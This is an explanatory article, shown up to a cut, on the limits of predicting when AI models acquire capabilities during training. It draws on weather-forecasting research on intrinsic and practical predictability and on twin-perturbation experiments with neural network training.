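# Intrinsic and practical limits on predicting when AI models gain capabilities during training

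## What it means for a capability to be unpredictable

AI models learn their abilities during training rather than being programmed with them. Many abilities build up slowly, but others appear abruptly, with the model failing at a task through thousands of rounds of training and then succeeding within a short stretch. Developers want to predict when these abrupt changes will happen, especially when the ability could do harm. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as quoted by Computer Weekly, describes the way models acquire new capabilities as "often difficult to predict, even for developers".

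That difficulty could have either of two causes. Today's measurements and theories may be too crude, in which case better ones would let us predict when a capability will appear. Or the timing may depend on differences too small for any instrument to detect, in which case better instruments would help only up to a point. Meteorologists have distinguished these two situations since the 1960s. The same distinction applies to AI training, with one large difference in what the forecaster can know.

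### How training works

Most of this research concerns language models. A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, which start out random. At each training step, a program feeds the model a batch of text, computes the loss, which is the average penalty for wrong predictions, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have lowered it. Researchers also report perplexity, the exponential of the loss. A run is one training of one model from start to finish, and a checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during the run.

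van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, offer a concrete case. They extended Pythia, a public family of language models made for research. Each run takes 143,000 steps of about two million tokens and leaves 154 checkpoints, crowded into the first thousand steps and then one every thousand. For each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, there are ten runs that differ only in the seed. The seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, here the starting weights and the way the program shuffles and packs the text. Everything else that the developer chooses makes up the recipe: architecture, data, size, settings, and the optimiser, which is the rule for turning errors into adjustments.

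A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives the loss, or sometimes a test score, as a function of computing power, data or model size. As models grow, their ability to predict text improves smoothly, while their performance on individual tasks is much choppier, according to an explainer by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Both can be true because the loss averages over an enormous number of predictions, and a single skill may affect very few of them.

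### Two axes of emergence

Researchers call the sudden arrival of a capability emergence, and they use the word along two different axes.

The first axis is size. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, recount a much-cited example, three-digit addition. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. This compares finished models rather than one model during training. Researchers dispute how much such jumps depend on the scoring method.

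The second axis is time within a single training run. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic followed 34 models through training in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). They found that, in a short window early in training, every model with more than one layer acquired most of its ability to use earlier text in predicting later text.

A capability that jumps with model size need not jump during training, or vice versa. A skill could grow gradually in every run and still separate small models from large ones, if the small ones never get far. But size and timing are related. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that larger Pythia models tend to learn a given skill earlier in training, and that more of their seeds learn it at all. If small models would learn a skill only after their runs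 had ended, a survey of finished models would show it absent below some size and present above it, although the underlying difference was one of timing. A team planning its next model has to forecast how capabilities change with size, while a team watching a run in progress has to forecast how they change over time.

Krakauer and colleagues rightly complain that this literature rarely explains what "cannot be predicted" means. Weather forecasting supplies most of the missing explanation.

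### Intrinsic and practical limits

*Practical and Intrinsic Predictability of Severe and Convective Weather at the Mesoscales* (Melhauser and Zhang, 2012) defines two kinds of predictability, in wording that goes back to the meteorologist Edward Lorenz. Practical predictability is "the ability to predict based on the procedures currently available". Intrinsic predictability is "the extent to which prediction is possible if an optimum procedure is used". For weather, an optimum procedure is a nearly perfect model of the atmosphere that starts from nearly perfect knowledge of its state. *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) quotes a stricter definition, in which the intrinsic limit "cannot be extended by any means".

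The word "nearly" matters because a deterministic system has no limit on its predictability if its state and laws are known exactly. The limit comes from the growth of errors too small to remove. *Predictability* (Lorenz, 2009), a paper that dates from 1996, therefore treats the rate at which an error grows or decays as the key to how predictable a system is.

Researchers can look for the limit by running a forecast model several times from almost identical states and seeing how the forecasts diverge. Zhang and colleagues used starting differences a tenth the size of today's real uncertainty. For a cold surge over northern Europe in January 2016, the resulting 15-day forecasts differed so much that they were little better than weather picked at random for the season. In *Intrinsic versus Practical Limits of Multi-Scale Atmospheric Predictability*, Zhang uses simulations to describe the difference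 between the two kinds of limit. In dry air, reducing the starting error improves the forecast however small the error already is, but in moist air with strong convection, the gains fade once the error is small enough.

Both limits can apply to one event. Melhauser and Zhang ran 40 simulations of a storm that crossed Nebraska and Iowa in June 2003, each from a starting state within realistic error. Some produced the long line of storms that actually formed, and others produced scattered storm cells. More accurate observations might have narrowed that spread. But the real storm may have been close to a point where tiny differences decide between the two outcomes and greater accuracy no longer helps.

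When a forecast fails, it is hard to tell whether it has reached an intrinsic limit or only a practical one. In *Atmospheric predictability experiments with a large numerical model*, Lorenz (1982) uses the instability of the atmosphere to set an upper bound on its predictability, and the skill forecasters already show to set a lower bound. One successful method proves that something is predictable at least that far ahead, but a failed method doesn't prove that it is unpredictable, because a better method might work. Upper bounds are also uncertain because they come from models. *Lorenz's View on the Predictability Limit of the Atmosphere* (2023) traces the two-week limit on weather forecasts to a 1960s estimate that small errors double in five days, and argues that nobody has established two weeks as the intrinsic limit.

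The state of a training run consists of the current weights, the optimiser's running totals and the text still to come. The training program determines how that state changes. An intrinsic limit is the uncertainty about a coming capability that would remain even if someone knew the state almost exactly and had a nearly perfect account of how training changes it. A practical limit is the uncertainty that remains with today's probes, theories and computing budgets.

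Unlike a meteorologist, who never has the full state of the atmosphere, a developer has every weight of the model and the program that will change them. The developer could copy the run and let the copy train ahead. If the hardware repeated its arithmetic exactly, the copy would forecast the original perfectly, but this would require a second run. Forecasters lack a method that takes much less computation than the run itself. Any such method simplifies the state or the dynamics, which introduces small errors, so its accuracy depends on whether those errors stay small, as in weather forecasting.

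### The four parts of a forecast

A claim that something is unpredictable is incomplete unless it specifies four things: the quantity to forecast, the tolerance (how wrong the forecast may be), the lead time, and the information the forecaster has. For example, Zhang and colleagues put the practical limit on lead time for midlatitude weather forecasts at around ten days. The quantity is usually the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, across the map. The tolerance is a correlation of at least 60% between predicted and observed departures from normal, and the information is what the best current observations and models provide. Thirty years earlier, with poorer information, the limit was seven days. Cutting the starting error tenfold would extend the limit by up to five days for large weather systems and by much less for thunderstorms.

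Whether a training run counts as predictable can depend on which quantity is being forecast. Van der Wal and colleagues found that the average test accuracy of a given model size hardly depends on the seed, except in two runs that had sudden spikes in the loss. Yet at the end of training, models that differ only in seed show no more than moderate agreement on individual questions, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. These models are therefore predictable to someone forecasting the average score but not to someone forecasting particular answers. Similarly, it can be predictable that a model will learn a skill but not when. In the experiments of Baherwani and colleagues, all ten seeds at each of the two largest sizes had learned a repetition task by the end of training, but at different times.

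The clearest numbers on tolerance and lead time come from *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026). Howe trained thirty small models with the same recipe but different random seeds, and recorded the step at which each could copy a repeated sequence. These steps ranged from 5,650 to 7,400. A forecaster who knew that range could predict "step 6,500, give or take 900" for every run and always be right, but that prediction would be too imprecise if the tolerance were 150 steps.

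Lead time separates forecasting from detection. A rule that used only the loss ranked Howe's thirty runs by when the capability arrived almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.977. Howe calls this a nowcast because the rule's signal came a median of 50 steps before the arrival, when the change was already under way.

### One skill at three levels of information

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, illustrates the copying skill with the sequence A B C A B, which naturally continues with C. Early in training, a model guesses from overall token frequencies and gets no benefit from having seen A B before. In the models Olsson and colleagues studied, this changed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training.

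The change has a known mechanism. An attention head is a component that lets the model use particular earlier tokens to predict the next one. Copying needs two heads in sequence. The first marks each token with the identity of the token before it. The second, the induction head, uses those marks to find the token that followed the current one last time, and makes the model more likely to predict it. Predictions of when this pair will form depend on what information the forecaster has.

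**The recipe alone.** Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted a formula for the training step U at which induction heads start to form:

$$U \approx \frac{574{,}000}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

B is the number of text sequences per step and C is the number of tokens in each. Predicted and observed times of the jump, measured in training tokens, correlate at 0.986 across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. That is impressive for a forecast made before training starts, but the correlation spans a huge range of training recipes and hides sizeable errors on individual ones. For Pythia (B = 1,024, C = 2,048), the formula predicts the jump at about step 390, or 0.8 billion tokens. Howe found that it happened between the checkpoints at 1.1 and 2.1 billion tokens. The formula is precise enough to give a planner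 the order of magnitude, but not to decide which checkpoint to test.

Aoyama and colleagues also found that model size made no significant difference to the date, which seems to contradict Baherwani and colleagues, whose larger models learned to repeat sooner. The most likely explanation is that the two groups dated different events. One dated the first upturn in an attention pattern, and the other dated a correct answer to one particular prompt.

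**The recipe and the seed.** The formula gives one date per recipe, so it cannot predict the spread among Howe's thirty runs. Nor can it predict which of the smallest models that Baherwani and colleagues examined would never learn the repetition task. Recipe and seed together fully specify the starting weights and all the text to come. In practice, though, knowing the seed adds almost nothing, because no known theory leads from a seed to a date without carrying out the training. A forecaster can instead train the same recipe with many other seeds and quote the range of dates. Provided that repeating a run exactly really does give the same date, this limit is purely practical, because the recipe and seed determine the date even though nobody can work it out from them without training the model.

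A forecaster can also stop a run partway and inspect the model's internals. Howe tracked the first head of the pair, the precursor, and issued a forecast when its strength crossed a fixed threshold. The copying skill appeared a median of 975 steps later, about 15% of the run. Forecast intervals 300 steps wide contained the true date for all fifteen held-out seeds, while the dates across the whole set had a spread of 1,750 steps. External tests showed a slight improvement in copying before the jump, but it did not help predict when the jump would come.

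The forecaster may not need much of the state. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reduces the training of a simplified model to 19 numbers, three of which make up the induction head. Training only those three produced the head just as well, and slightly faster.

This is the best case available, but it is narrow. Howe's thirty models had two layers and learned an artificial language, and other researchers had already identified the skill's precursor. Howe concedes that most capabilities of concern have no known precursor. For those, nobody yet knows how to read the weights of an open checkpoint.

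### Why the kind of limit matters

Olsson and colleagues point out that if capabilities can form abruptly, so can undesired or dangerous behaviour. CSET adds that sudden jumps may leave too little time to prepare a response. What a developer should do depends on whether the limit on prediction is practical or intrinsic. If it is practical, the developer can get more warning by spending on more frequent checkpoints, better probes, batches of small trial runs and research into precursors. Under an intrinsic limit, such spending eventually gives no further warning. The developer then needs safety margins, such as stopping for tests well before the earliest plausible date, and containment that would hold even if the model already had the capability.

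Often a developer will not know which limit applies. Mistaking an intrinsic limit for a practical one is the worse error, because the developer then relies on a warning that may never come, while the reverse error wastes time and some computing power. Until somebody has shown a forecast that works for the capability in question, it is safer to rely on the margins.

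## How small errors set a limit on forecasts

A forecast starts from a slightly wrong picture of the present and stays useful as long as that error stays small. Better measurement can extend that time, but how much depends on whether small errors grow faster than large ones.

### Exponential growth

Suppose that two nearly identical states move apart at a constant relative rate λ, the error growth rate. A starting error e₀ then grows as

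$$e(t) = e_0\,e^{\lambda t}$$

and λ is the system's Lyapunov exponent. The forecast horizon T is the time at which the error reaches the tolerance, D. Setting e(T) = D and solving for T gives

$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\ln\frac{D}{e_0}$$

Suppose errors double every two days and the starting error is 1/64 of the tolerance. The error reaches the tolerance after six doublings, so the horizon is 12 days. Halving the starting error allows one more doubling, which extends the horizon by only two days. To extend it to 24 days, the forecaster would have to measure 64 times more accurately, reducing the starting error to 1/4,096 of the tolerance.

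Lorenz found this sensitivity in 1963 in a highly simplified model of convection, the overturning of a fluid heated from below. Even the smallest errors eventually destroyed all predictability in the model, but it gave no figure for the real atmosphere. *Lorenz's View on the Predictability Limit of the Atmosphere* quotes Lorenz recalling in 2007 that the model showed there were limits but "didn't tell you whether they were a week or year or what".

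In the formula, a forecast can reach any horizon if the starting error is small enough, because the horizon grows slowly but without limit as that error shrinks. Exponential error growth is therefore not proof of an intrinsic limit, though people often treat it as one. The forecaster is limited by how hard it is to reduce the starting error.

### Saturation

Errors cannot grow forever. Two forecasts for the same day can differ only about as much as two states picked at random from the same season. Lorenz's 1982 study allowed for this with a saturation level, E:

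$$\frac{de}{dt} = a\,e\left(1 - \frac{e}{E}\right)$$

While the error is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is exponential at rate a. By the time the error reaches half of E, its relative growth rate has halved, and at E growth stops. The solution is an S-shaped curve:

$$e(t) = \frac{E}{1 + \left(\frac{E}{e_0} - 1\right)e^{-at}}$$

A forecast is worthless once its error saturates, but saturation doesn't change how much a smaller starting error extends the horizon. When the starting error is far below E, halving it still adds one full doubling time. The horizon can have a ceiling only if small errors grow faster than large ones.

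### Errors that spread from small scales to large

Lorenz showed in 1969 how small errors could set a limit on weather forecasts. The atmosphere contains motions of every size, from gusts to waves thousands of kilometres long, and the small ones usually change faster. If observations capture everything down to a certain size but nothing smaller, the error begins in the smallest motions and soon makes them unpredictable. It then spreads to motions twice as large, then twice as large again, until it reaches the weather systems on a forecast map. Each step takes roughly one turnover time, the time a swirl of that size needs to turn over once.

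Whether the steps add up to a finite time depends on the energy spectrum, which describes how the energy of the wind divides among motions of different sizes. Write the spectrum as S(k) ∝ k⁻ᵖ, where k is the wavenumber. Doubling k halves the size of the motion. The turnover time is then roughly

$$\tau(k) \propto \left[k^3 S(k)\right]^{-1/2} \propto k^{-(3-p)/2}$$

If p is 5/3, each halving of size multiplies the turnover time by 2^(−2/3), or about 0.63. An error that starts in infinitely small motions therefore reaches the largest ones, whose turnover time is τ₀, after

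$$T = \tau_0\,(1 + 0.63 + 0.63^2 + \dots) = \frac{\tau_0}{1 - 0.63} \approx 2.7\,\tau_0$$

If p is 3, every step takes the same time and the sum grows without limit.

| Steps between the smallest observed motions and the largest | Horizon with a −3 spectrum | Horizon with a −5/3 spectrum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 τ₀ | 1.00 τ₀ |
| 2 | 2 τ₀ | 1.63 τ₀ |
| 5 | 5 τ₀ | 2.43 τ₀ |
| 10 | 10 τ₀ | 2.68 τ₀ |
| 20 | 20 τ₀ | 2.70 τ₀ |

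With the −5/3 spectrum, ten steps give 99% of the horizon possible with perfect observation. Lorenz's own calculation used 21 sizes of motion, from 40,000 kilometres down to 38 metres. Sun and Zhang (2020) reran an updated version in *A New Theoretical Framework for Understanding Multiscale Atmospheric Predictability*. They also found that each further cut in the starting error lengthened the horizon by about the same amount with a −3 spectrum, while the horizon levelled off with a −5/3 spectrum.

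The real atmosphere's spectrum has both slopes, about −3 for weather systems thousands of kilometres across and about −5/3 for motions of a few hundred kilometres or less. When Sun and Zhang combined the two, a tiny error first spread quickly through the small scales, in a time that hardly depended on its initial size, and then grew roughly exponentially in the large ones. Errors as big as those in today's forecasts skip the first stage, so experiments with only errors of that size would show ordinary exponential growth and no sign of a limit.

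For the same reason, a single Lyapunov exponent can mislead. It measures how fast infinitesimally small errors grow. Bednář and Kantz (2022), in *Prediction error growth in a more realistic atmospheric toy model*, note that the atmosphere's exponent is so large that, taken at face value, it would rule out useful weather forecasts. Forecasts work because the errors that matter to them are large and grow slowly. Measuring the growth rate at each size of error is therefore more informative than relying on a single exponent.

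### Identical-twin experiments

Meteorologists use the term "identical twins" for runs of one model that start from almost identical states. They treat the model as perfect and take the forecast limit to be the time at which the twins differ as much as two unrelated states would.

*Intrinsic versus Practical Limits of Atmospheric Predictability* (Sun and Zhang, 2016) applies the method to idealised versions of the large waves that produce storms outside the tropics, and finds the contrast between dry and moist air already mentioned. As Lorenz's argument requires, adding strong convection to the waves also changed the slope of the spectrum at intermediate scales from −3, which allows unlimited prediction, to about −5/3, which doesn't. But when the starting errors were as large as those in most operational forecasts, reducing them improved the forecasts in moist air too.

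Judt (2018), in *Insights into Atmospheric Predictability through Global Convection-Permitting Model Simulations*, simulated the whole globe instead of idealised waves. The model's grid cells were about 4 kilometres apart, close enough to simulate most storm clouds directly. Judt added random noise of about 0.01 degrees to the temperature field and ran three pairs of twin simulations for 20, 15 and 10 days. At first the energy of the error doubled in less than an hour, so halving the initial error energy would have extended the forecast by less than an hour. Growth slowed over the first two days, and between days 3 and 10 the doubling time averaged 1.6 days. The error saturated on day 17. Only one pair ran long enough to show this, and Judt sensibly gives the limit as two to three weeks.

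Judt also compared two imaginary forecasters. One knows the entire atmosphere except for some faint noise, and the other knows only the large weather systems. The first can forecast at most two days further ahead than the second.

Zhang and colleagues tested how much of this range today's forecasts already use. They took the European weather centre's operational model, with a 9-kilometre grid, and ran ten 20-day forecasts from each of six dates, three in winter and three in summer. One set of forecasts had realistic starting errors, and another had errors a tenth as large. The realistic errors saturated after 10 to 12 days and the smaller ones after 14 to 15. Errors grew in much the same way in a single pair of runs with an American model on a 3-kilometre grid. The team concludes that the intrinsic limit is about two weeks.

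The first improvements in measurement bring most of the gain. Cutting today's starting error by 20% would add about a day to the forecast, and halving it would add about two. A tenfold cut added five days at most. It would have added more than six if each halving had added two, so returns were already diminishing within the range the experiment covered.

For still smaller errors, Zhang and colleagues relied on a formula, an extended version of Lorenz's saturating equation:

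$$\frac{d\varepsilon}{dt} = (a\varepsilon + b)(1 - \varepsilon)$$

Here ε is the energy of the error as a fraction of its saturated level, and b stands for a steady supply of error from small-scale processes such as convection. Because of b, the error grows even from a perfect start. Setting ε to zero at the beginning and integrating gives the longest possible time before the error reaches a fraction f of saturation:

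$$T_{\max} = \frac{1}{a+b}\,\ln\frac{af+b}{b(1-f)}$$

This is finite for any positive b and infinite when b is zero, so the equation gives an intrinsic limit only when b is positive. The researchers estimated b by fitting the equation to their simulations. They calculated that reducing the starting ε to one ten-billionth would extend the forecasts made with a tenth of today's error by perhaps hours, or even minutes. That calculation is an extrapolation from a fitted curve, not an experiment, and it is the weakest step in the study.

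### The dispute over two weeks

Bo-Wen Shen and colleagues have challenged the two-week figure in several papers. They first object that it relies on a five-day doubling time for errors, which came from only one of the three large atmospheric models of the 1960s. According to *Lorenz's View on the Predictability Limit of the Atmosphere*, errors doubled in ten days in another and did not grow in the third.

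Judt reviews more recent estimates of the doubling time, which range from 1.2 to 1.7 days. If errors grow about three times as fast as the original calculation assumed, its agreement with modern results must be partly luck. Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit*, quote Lorenz's 1969 estimate of "perhaps three weeks", which he gave with a warning that its assumptions were hard to defend. They compare the two-week limit to Moore's Law, the observation that computer chips improve at a steady rate, and argue that both are extrapolations from experience and not laws of physics.

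They also criticise the 1969 model itself, which leaves out friction, radiation and the contrast between warm and cold air that drives storms outside the tropics. Its results are also sensitive to the assumed spectrum. When Lorenz changed the spectrum in a study published in 1984, motions 625 to 1,250 kilometres across became unpredictable after six days instead of a day and a half.

Shen has also disputed the series in a preprint, *Revisiting Lorenz's and Lilly's Empirical Formulas for Predictability Estimates* (2024), which argues that the constant factor of 0.63 does not emerge reliably from Lorenz's numbers, and that whether the series converges depends on how one divides up the scales. The second claim is correct as arithmetic, since adding a turnover time at each of the wavenumbers 1, 2, 3 and so on gives an infinite sum. But a referee replied that the physics determines the steps.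 An error takes about one turnover time to spread to motions of twice the size, so each step has to be a doubling. Equal steps in wavenumber would add a full turnover time for smaller and smaller relative changes in size. The referee seems right about this. The objection to 0.63 may still hold, but it affects the value of the ceiling more than whether there is one.

Bednář and Kantz fitted a different growth law to European forecasts from 1986 to 2011 and got a limit of 22 days. They could not tell from those data whether their law described the growth better than the equation used by Zhang and colleagues.

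The critics have a good case against treating two weeks as a fixed limit, but a weaker one against there being any limit. The modern twin experiments don't use the 1969 model, and diminishing returns appear in several independent weather models. But all of these experiments rely on the assumption that small errors grow in the model as they do in the real atmosphere.

### When the forecasting model hides the limit

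That assumption can fail badly, even in a model that forecasts well. Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, tested six AI weather models, which learn from records of past weather and mostly don't use the equations of physics. They use "butterfly effect" only for the rapid growth of tiny errors from small scales to large, which creates an intrinsic limit, and not for sensitivity to the starting state in general. They compared the AI models with ICON, a conventional model built on physical equations.

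The researchers varied the starting error in ten steps, from today's level down to a thousandth of it, and measured the forecast horizon as the time the error's energy took to reach a quarter of its saturated level. In ICON, the horizon lengthened steadily as the starting error fell to about a tenth of today's level. Further cuts added less, and the horizon levelled off at 12 to 13 days. These runs used errors a hundred times smaller than the smallest that Zhang and colleagues had simulated, so they provide experimental support for a result that the earlier study had only extrapolated.

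None of the six AI models reproduced the physical process. The horizons of Pangu-Weather and Aurora kept rising in a straight line with every cut, as if the atmosphere had no intrinsic limit. Those of FourCastNet and NeuralGCM did the same on ordinary processors (CPUs). On the graphics processors (GPUs) their developers intended them for, the horizons levelled off because of numerical noise, clearly for NeuralGCM and only slightly for FourCastNet. GPUs run these models with less precise arithmetic, and the rounding errors were probably larger than the disturbances under study. Noise also gave GraphCast a limit of about 15 days on one kind of chip and 17 on the other. GenCast showed a faint and doubtful limit.

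Selz and Craig trace the failure to the training data. The AI models learned from reconstructions of past weather whose errors are about as large as those in the starting state of a modern forecast, so the data contain no examples of how an error a thousand times smaller would grow. Neither a larger model nor a different architecture helped. This hardly matters for everyday forecasting, where errors are large and the AI models forecast about as well as conventional models. Selz and Craig trust the conventional models about the limits, though they acknowledge that Vonich and Hakim take a different view.

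These results show that a surrogate, a model that stands in for the real system, can be accurate for errors of the usual size and still miss a limit on forecasts, or show a limit that is only an artefact of the computer. Forecasts of AI training based on a simplified version of it carry the same risk, because errors that stay small in the simplified version may still grow in the actual training run.

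### Two tests for any system

The weather research suggests two questions to ask about any system that someone hopes to forecast.

To test whether the horizon keeps growing as the starting error shrinks, researchers can start pairs of runs with disturbances that span several orders of magnitude and plot the horizon against the logarithm of the disturbance. A straight line means that more accuracy will always give more warning, with the error having to shrink by the same factor for each extra day or training step. A curve that flattens as the disturbance shrinks points to an intrinsic limit. Selz and Craig measure this flattening with an index equal to 1 minus the ratio of the slope at small errors to the slope at large ones, so it is 0 for a straight line and 1 for a plateau.

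The test needs disturbances small enough to reach the plateau, if there is one. It also needs a control pair of undisturbed runs to show how much difference the hardware alone makes. AI developers can run the test on copies of the actual training run, so they don't need a surrogate.

**Some quantities stay predictable for longer than others.** The two-week figure applies to large weather systems. In the forecasts by Zhang and colleagues with a tenth of today's error, winds at scales below 200 kilometres became unpredictable in less than three days, and those below 1,000 kilometres in less than ten. After 20 days, Judt's twin simulations still partly matched in the stratosphere and in patterns more than 8,000 kilometres across. Averages and probabilities can also stay predictable for longer than the weather at a particular moment.

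The apparent limit on a forecast also depends on how error is measured. In Judt's simulations, Typhoon Son-Tinh was in almost the same place in both twins on day 7.5 and looked much the same. Yet the error at scales of up to a few hundred kilometres was close to saturation by day 5, which would suggest that forecasts of individual storms were already useless. The point-by-point comparison of winds didn't show that the twins still agreed on the typhoon's position, which is what people on the coast would want to know. Similarly, two copies of a training run could end up with very different weights and still gain a capability at the same step.

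## How far small disturbances change a training run

Summers and Dinneen (2021) ran twin experiments on AI training in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*. They changed one weight in a network's first layer by the smallest amount a 32-bit number can represent. After training, networks that started with this one-bit difference varied about as much as networks with completely different starting weights.

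That test disturbs only the start of training. A developer would also want to know whether a run stays this sensitive to small disturbances as training continues, and whether the resulting networks differ in ways that matter.

### The spawn-and-perturb test

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, designed an experiment that can disturb a run at any point:

1. Train a network to step t.
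2. Copy it, and add a small disturbance to the weights of one copy.
3. Train both copies to the end on the same batches in the same order, with every other random choice the same.
4. Compare the two finished networks.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with other values of t and other sizes of disturbance. In each pair, a single disturbance was the only difference between the two copies. Earlier experiments of this type gave the copies different batches from step t onwards, which mixes the effect of one small difference with the effects of thousands of later ones. The researchers also ran control pairs with no disturbance, and these finished identical, so the hardware added no noise.

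Disturbance sizes are relative to the scale of the network's random starting weights, so 0.01 means about 1% of that scale. One kind of disturbance imitates an extra training step on another batch of data, so it points in a direction that training might well have taken. The other kind is random noise in all directions. Most tests used ResNet-20, a small image-recognition network trained for 25,000 steps to sort photographs into ten classes.

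### Four ways to compare the twins

The simplest measure is the distance between the two networks' weights, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding weights. This distance can mislead because two networks with different weights may compute the same function.

The loss barrier takes more account of what the networks do. Imagine changing one twin into the other by moving all its weights in a straight line, and measuring the loss along the way. If θ and θ′ are the two sets of weights and L is the loss, the barrier is

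$$B = \max_{0<\alpha<1}\Big[L\big(\alpha\theta + (1-\alpha)\theta'\big) - \alpha L(\theta) - (1-\alpha)L(\theta')\Big]$$

A barrier near zero means the blends perform about as well as the twins, so both twins lie in the same basin, a connected region of low loss. A high barrier means training took them to different basins.

The barrier could be high only because the twins' neurons are ordered differently. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the network's output. The third measure therefore reorders one twin's neurons to match the other's as closely as possible, then computes the barrier again. If the barrier falls, the twins had learned much the same thing. If it stays high, either the twins differ in more than neuron order or the matching algorithm missed a better arrangement.

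The fourth measure compares the twins' internal representations instead of their weights. Both networks process the same 1,000 images, and a statistic called Angular CKA compares the activity in their last block of layers. The result is an angle from 0 degrees, for matching representations, to 90 degrees, for unrelated ones.

### Fragile at first, sturdier later

At the very start of training, a disturbance of 0.01% produced large barriers. Kwok and colleagues then shrank the disturbance by applying it to fewer and fewer weights, and found that changing a single weight was enough. That change is well below the noise hardware normally introduces.

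Training quickly becomes less fragile. The same disturbances had much less effect when they came 0.5% of the way through the run, at about step 125. After the halfway point, only a disturbance of about 10% produced any barrier. Both kinds of disturbance led to high barriers at the start, so the cause is the state of the untrained network rather than the direction of the disturbance, though direction mattered more later in training.

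Reordering the neurons did not lower the barriers, and twins with higher barriers also had less similar representations. The disturbance had therefore changed what happens inside the networks, but the twins still finished with nearly identical losses.

The training recipe affects how sensitive a run is to small disturbances at the start. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, usually rises from near zero during a warm-up period. Lengthening the warm-up tenfold made training more stable, as did using a wider network with fewer layers. Doing both helped further but did not remove the barriers at the start. The paper gives contradictory results for batch size and weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero). According to the main text, larger batches increase stability and weight decay reduces it, but an appendix reports the opposite for both.

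Networks with previous training are far less sensitive to small disturbances. Kwok and colleagues took a larger image network that had already learned a hundred classes and trained it further on the ten-class task. Disturbances of up to 1% left no measurable barrier. The twins' weights still ended about 39 units apart after a disturbance of 0.001% and about 40 after one of 1%. The twins were in the same basin, so weight distance alone would overstate how much they had diverged.

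More pre-training does not always make a model more stable, though. The team also tested BERT, a language model, after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pre-training. On two of the five language tasks, the twins from the latest checkpoint had the highest barriers. OLMo, a language model with about a billion parameters, was also less stable after longer pre-training when it was trained to solve maths problems. The researchers suggest that long pre-training may fit a model so closely to its original data that small changes destabilise it, but they did not test this.

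The language-model results so far all concern further training of finished or half-finished models. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) describes similar experiments during pre-training. The researchers slightly disturbed a checkpoint, then trained the original and disturbed versions for 1,000 more steps. The two models' most likely next tokens then differed up to 27% of the time if the checkpoint was sensitive, but only 1–1.5% of the time if it was insensitive. The sensitive periods were short and recurred across seeds and model sizes even while training was going smoothly, so a developer can't tell from a calm loss curve whether a run is in one. Disturbing the optimiser's running totals changed the updates as strongly as disturbing the weights, so a forecaster needs accurate values for both.

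### Do the differences grow exponentially?

The horizon formula for exponential growth would apply to training if twins moved apart at a constant relative rate. For plain gradient descent, in which each step moves the weights directly down the slope of the loss, the growth of a small error e in one direction is roughly

$$e_{t+1} \approx (1 - \eta h)\,e_t$$

where η is the learning rate and h is the curvature of the loss in that direction. In a gently curved valley, the factor in brackets is between 0 and 1, and the twins move closer together. They separate where the loss curves downwards (h below 0), or where a valley is so steep that each step overshoots the bottom by more than the last (ηh above 2).

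The learning rate therefore strongly affects how fast an error grows. If h is −1, an error doubles in about 70 steps at a learning rate of 0.01 and in a single step at a learning rate of 1. Growth is exponential only while the growth factor stays roughly constant, and in a real run the curvature keeps changing.

Kwok and colleagues looked for exponential growth in ResNet-20 and found none in either the weight distance or the barrier. A group of physicists in Spain found it in smaller networks.

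Danovski, Soriano and Lacasa (2024), in *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training*, trained an 83-parameter network to identify three species of iris. They used all the training data at every step to remove the noise from batches. With a learning rate of 0.01, disturbed copies of the network drifted apart slowly and irregularly. With a learning rate of 1, the network still learned the task, but the distance between copies grew exponentially at first, doubling about every two steps (a Lyapunov exponent of about 0.33 per step). This exponent is an average that excludes about a tenth of the starting points, which showed no clear exponential growth.

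Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2025), in *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks*, extended the work to a network with about 50,000 weights that reads handwritten digits. At a learning rate of 10, the exponent was about 0.68, which means a small difference roughly doubled at every step. In their example run, this growth lasted about 30 steps, enough to multiply a difference by about 700 million, before the distance levelled off. The network reached 90% accuracy soonest at a learning rate of about 7.5, where nearly every starting point showed exponential growth. Chaos of this type can therefore occur in successful training, although these learning rates are unusually large.

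At that rate of growth, better measurement adds very little warning. Halving the initial error would add one step. Extending the 30 steps to 60 would require an error 700 million times smaller than the 10⁻⁸ the researchers used. For a weight close to 1, a 64-bit number cannot represent a difference that small.

Danovski and colleagues also varied the size of the disturbance from 10⁻² down to 10⁻¹⁴, a version of the plateau test from weather research. As the disturbance shrank, the exponent settled at a constant value. Very small errors did not grow faster than slightly larger ones, so the horizon in that network should keep lengthening with each cut in the error until rounding limits how small the error can be. By the definitions used for weather, this limit is practical but very tight.

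### Why the measurements differ

| Study | Network | Learning rate | Steps examined | Growth of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwok and colleagues | ResNet-20 | Rises to 0.1, then falls | Whole run of 25,000 | Not exponential |
| Danovski and colleagues | 83 parameters | 0.01, constant | Whole run | Slow and irregular |
| Danovski and colleagues | 83 parameters | 1, constant | Early steps | Doubles in about 2 steps |
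| Jiménez-González and colleagues | About 50,000 weights | 10, constant | About the first 30 | Doubles in about 1 step |

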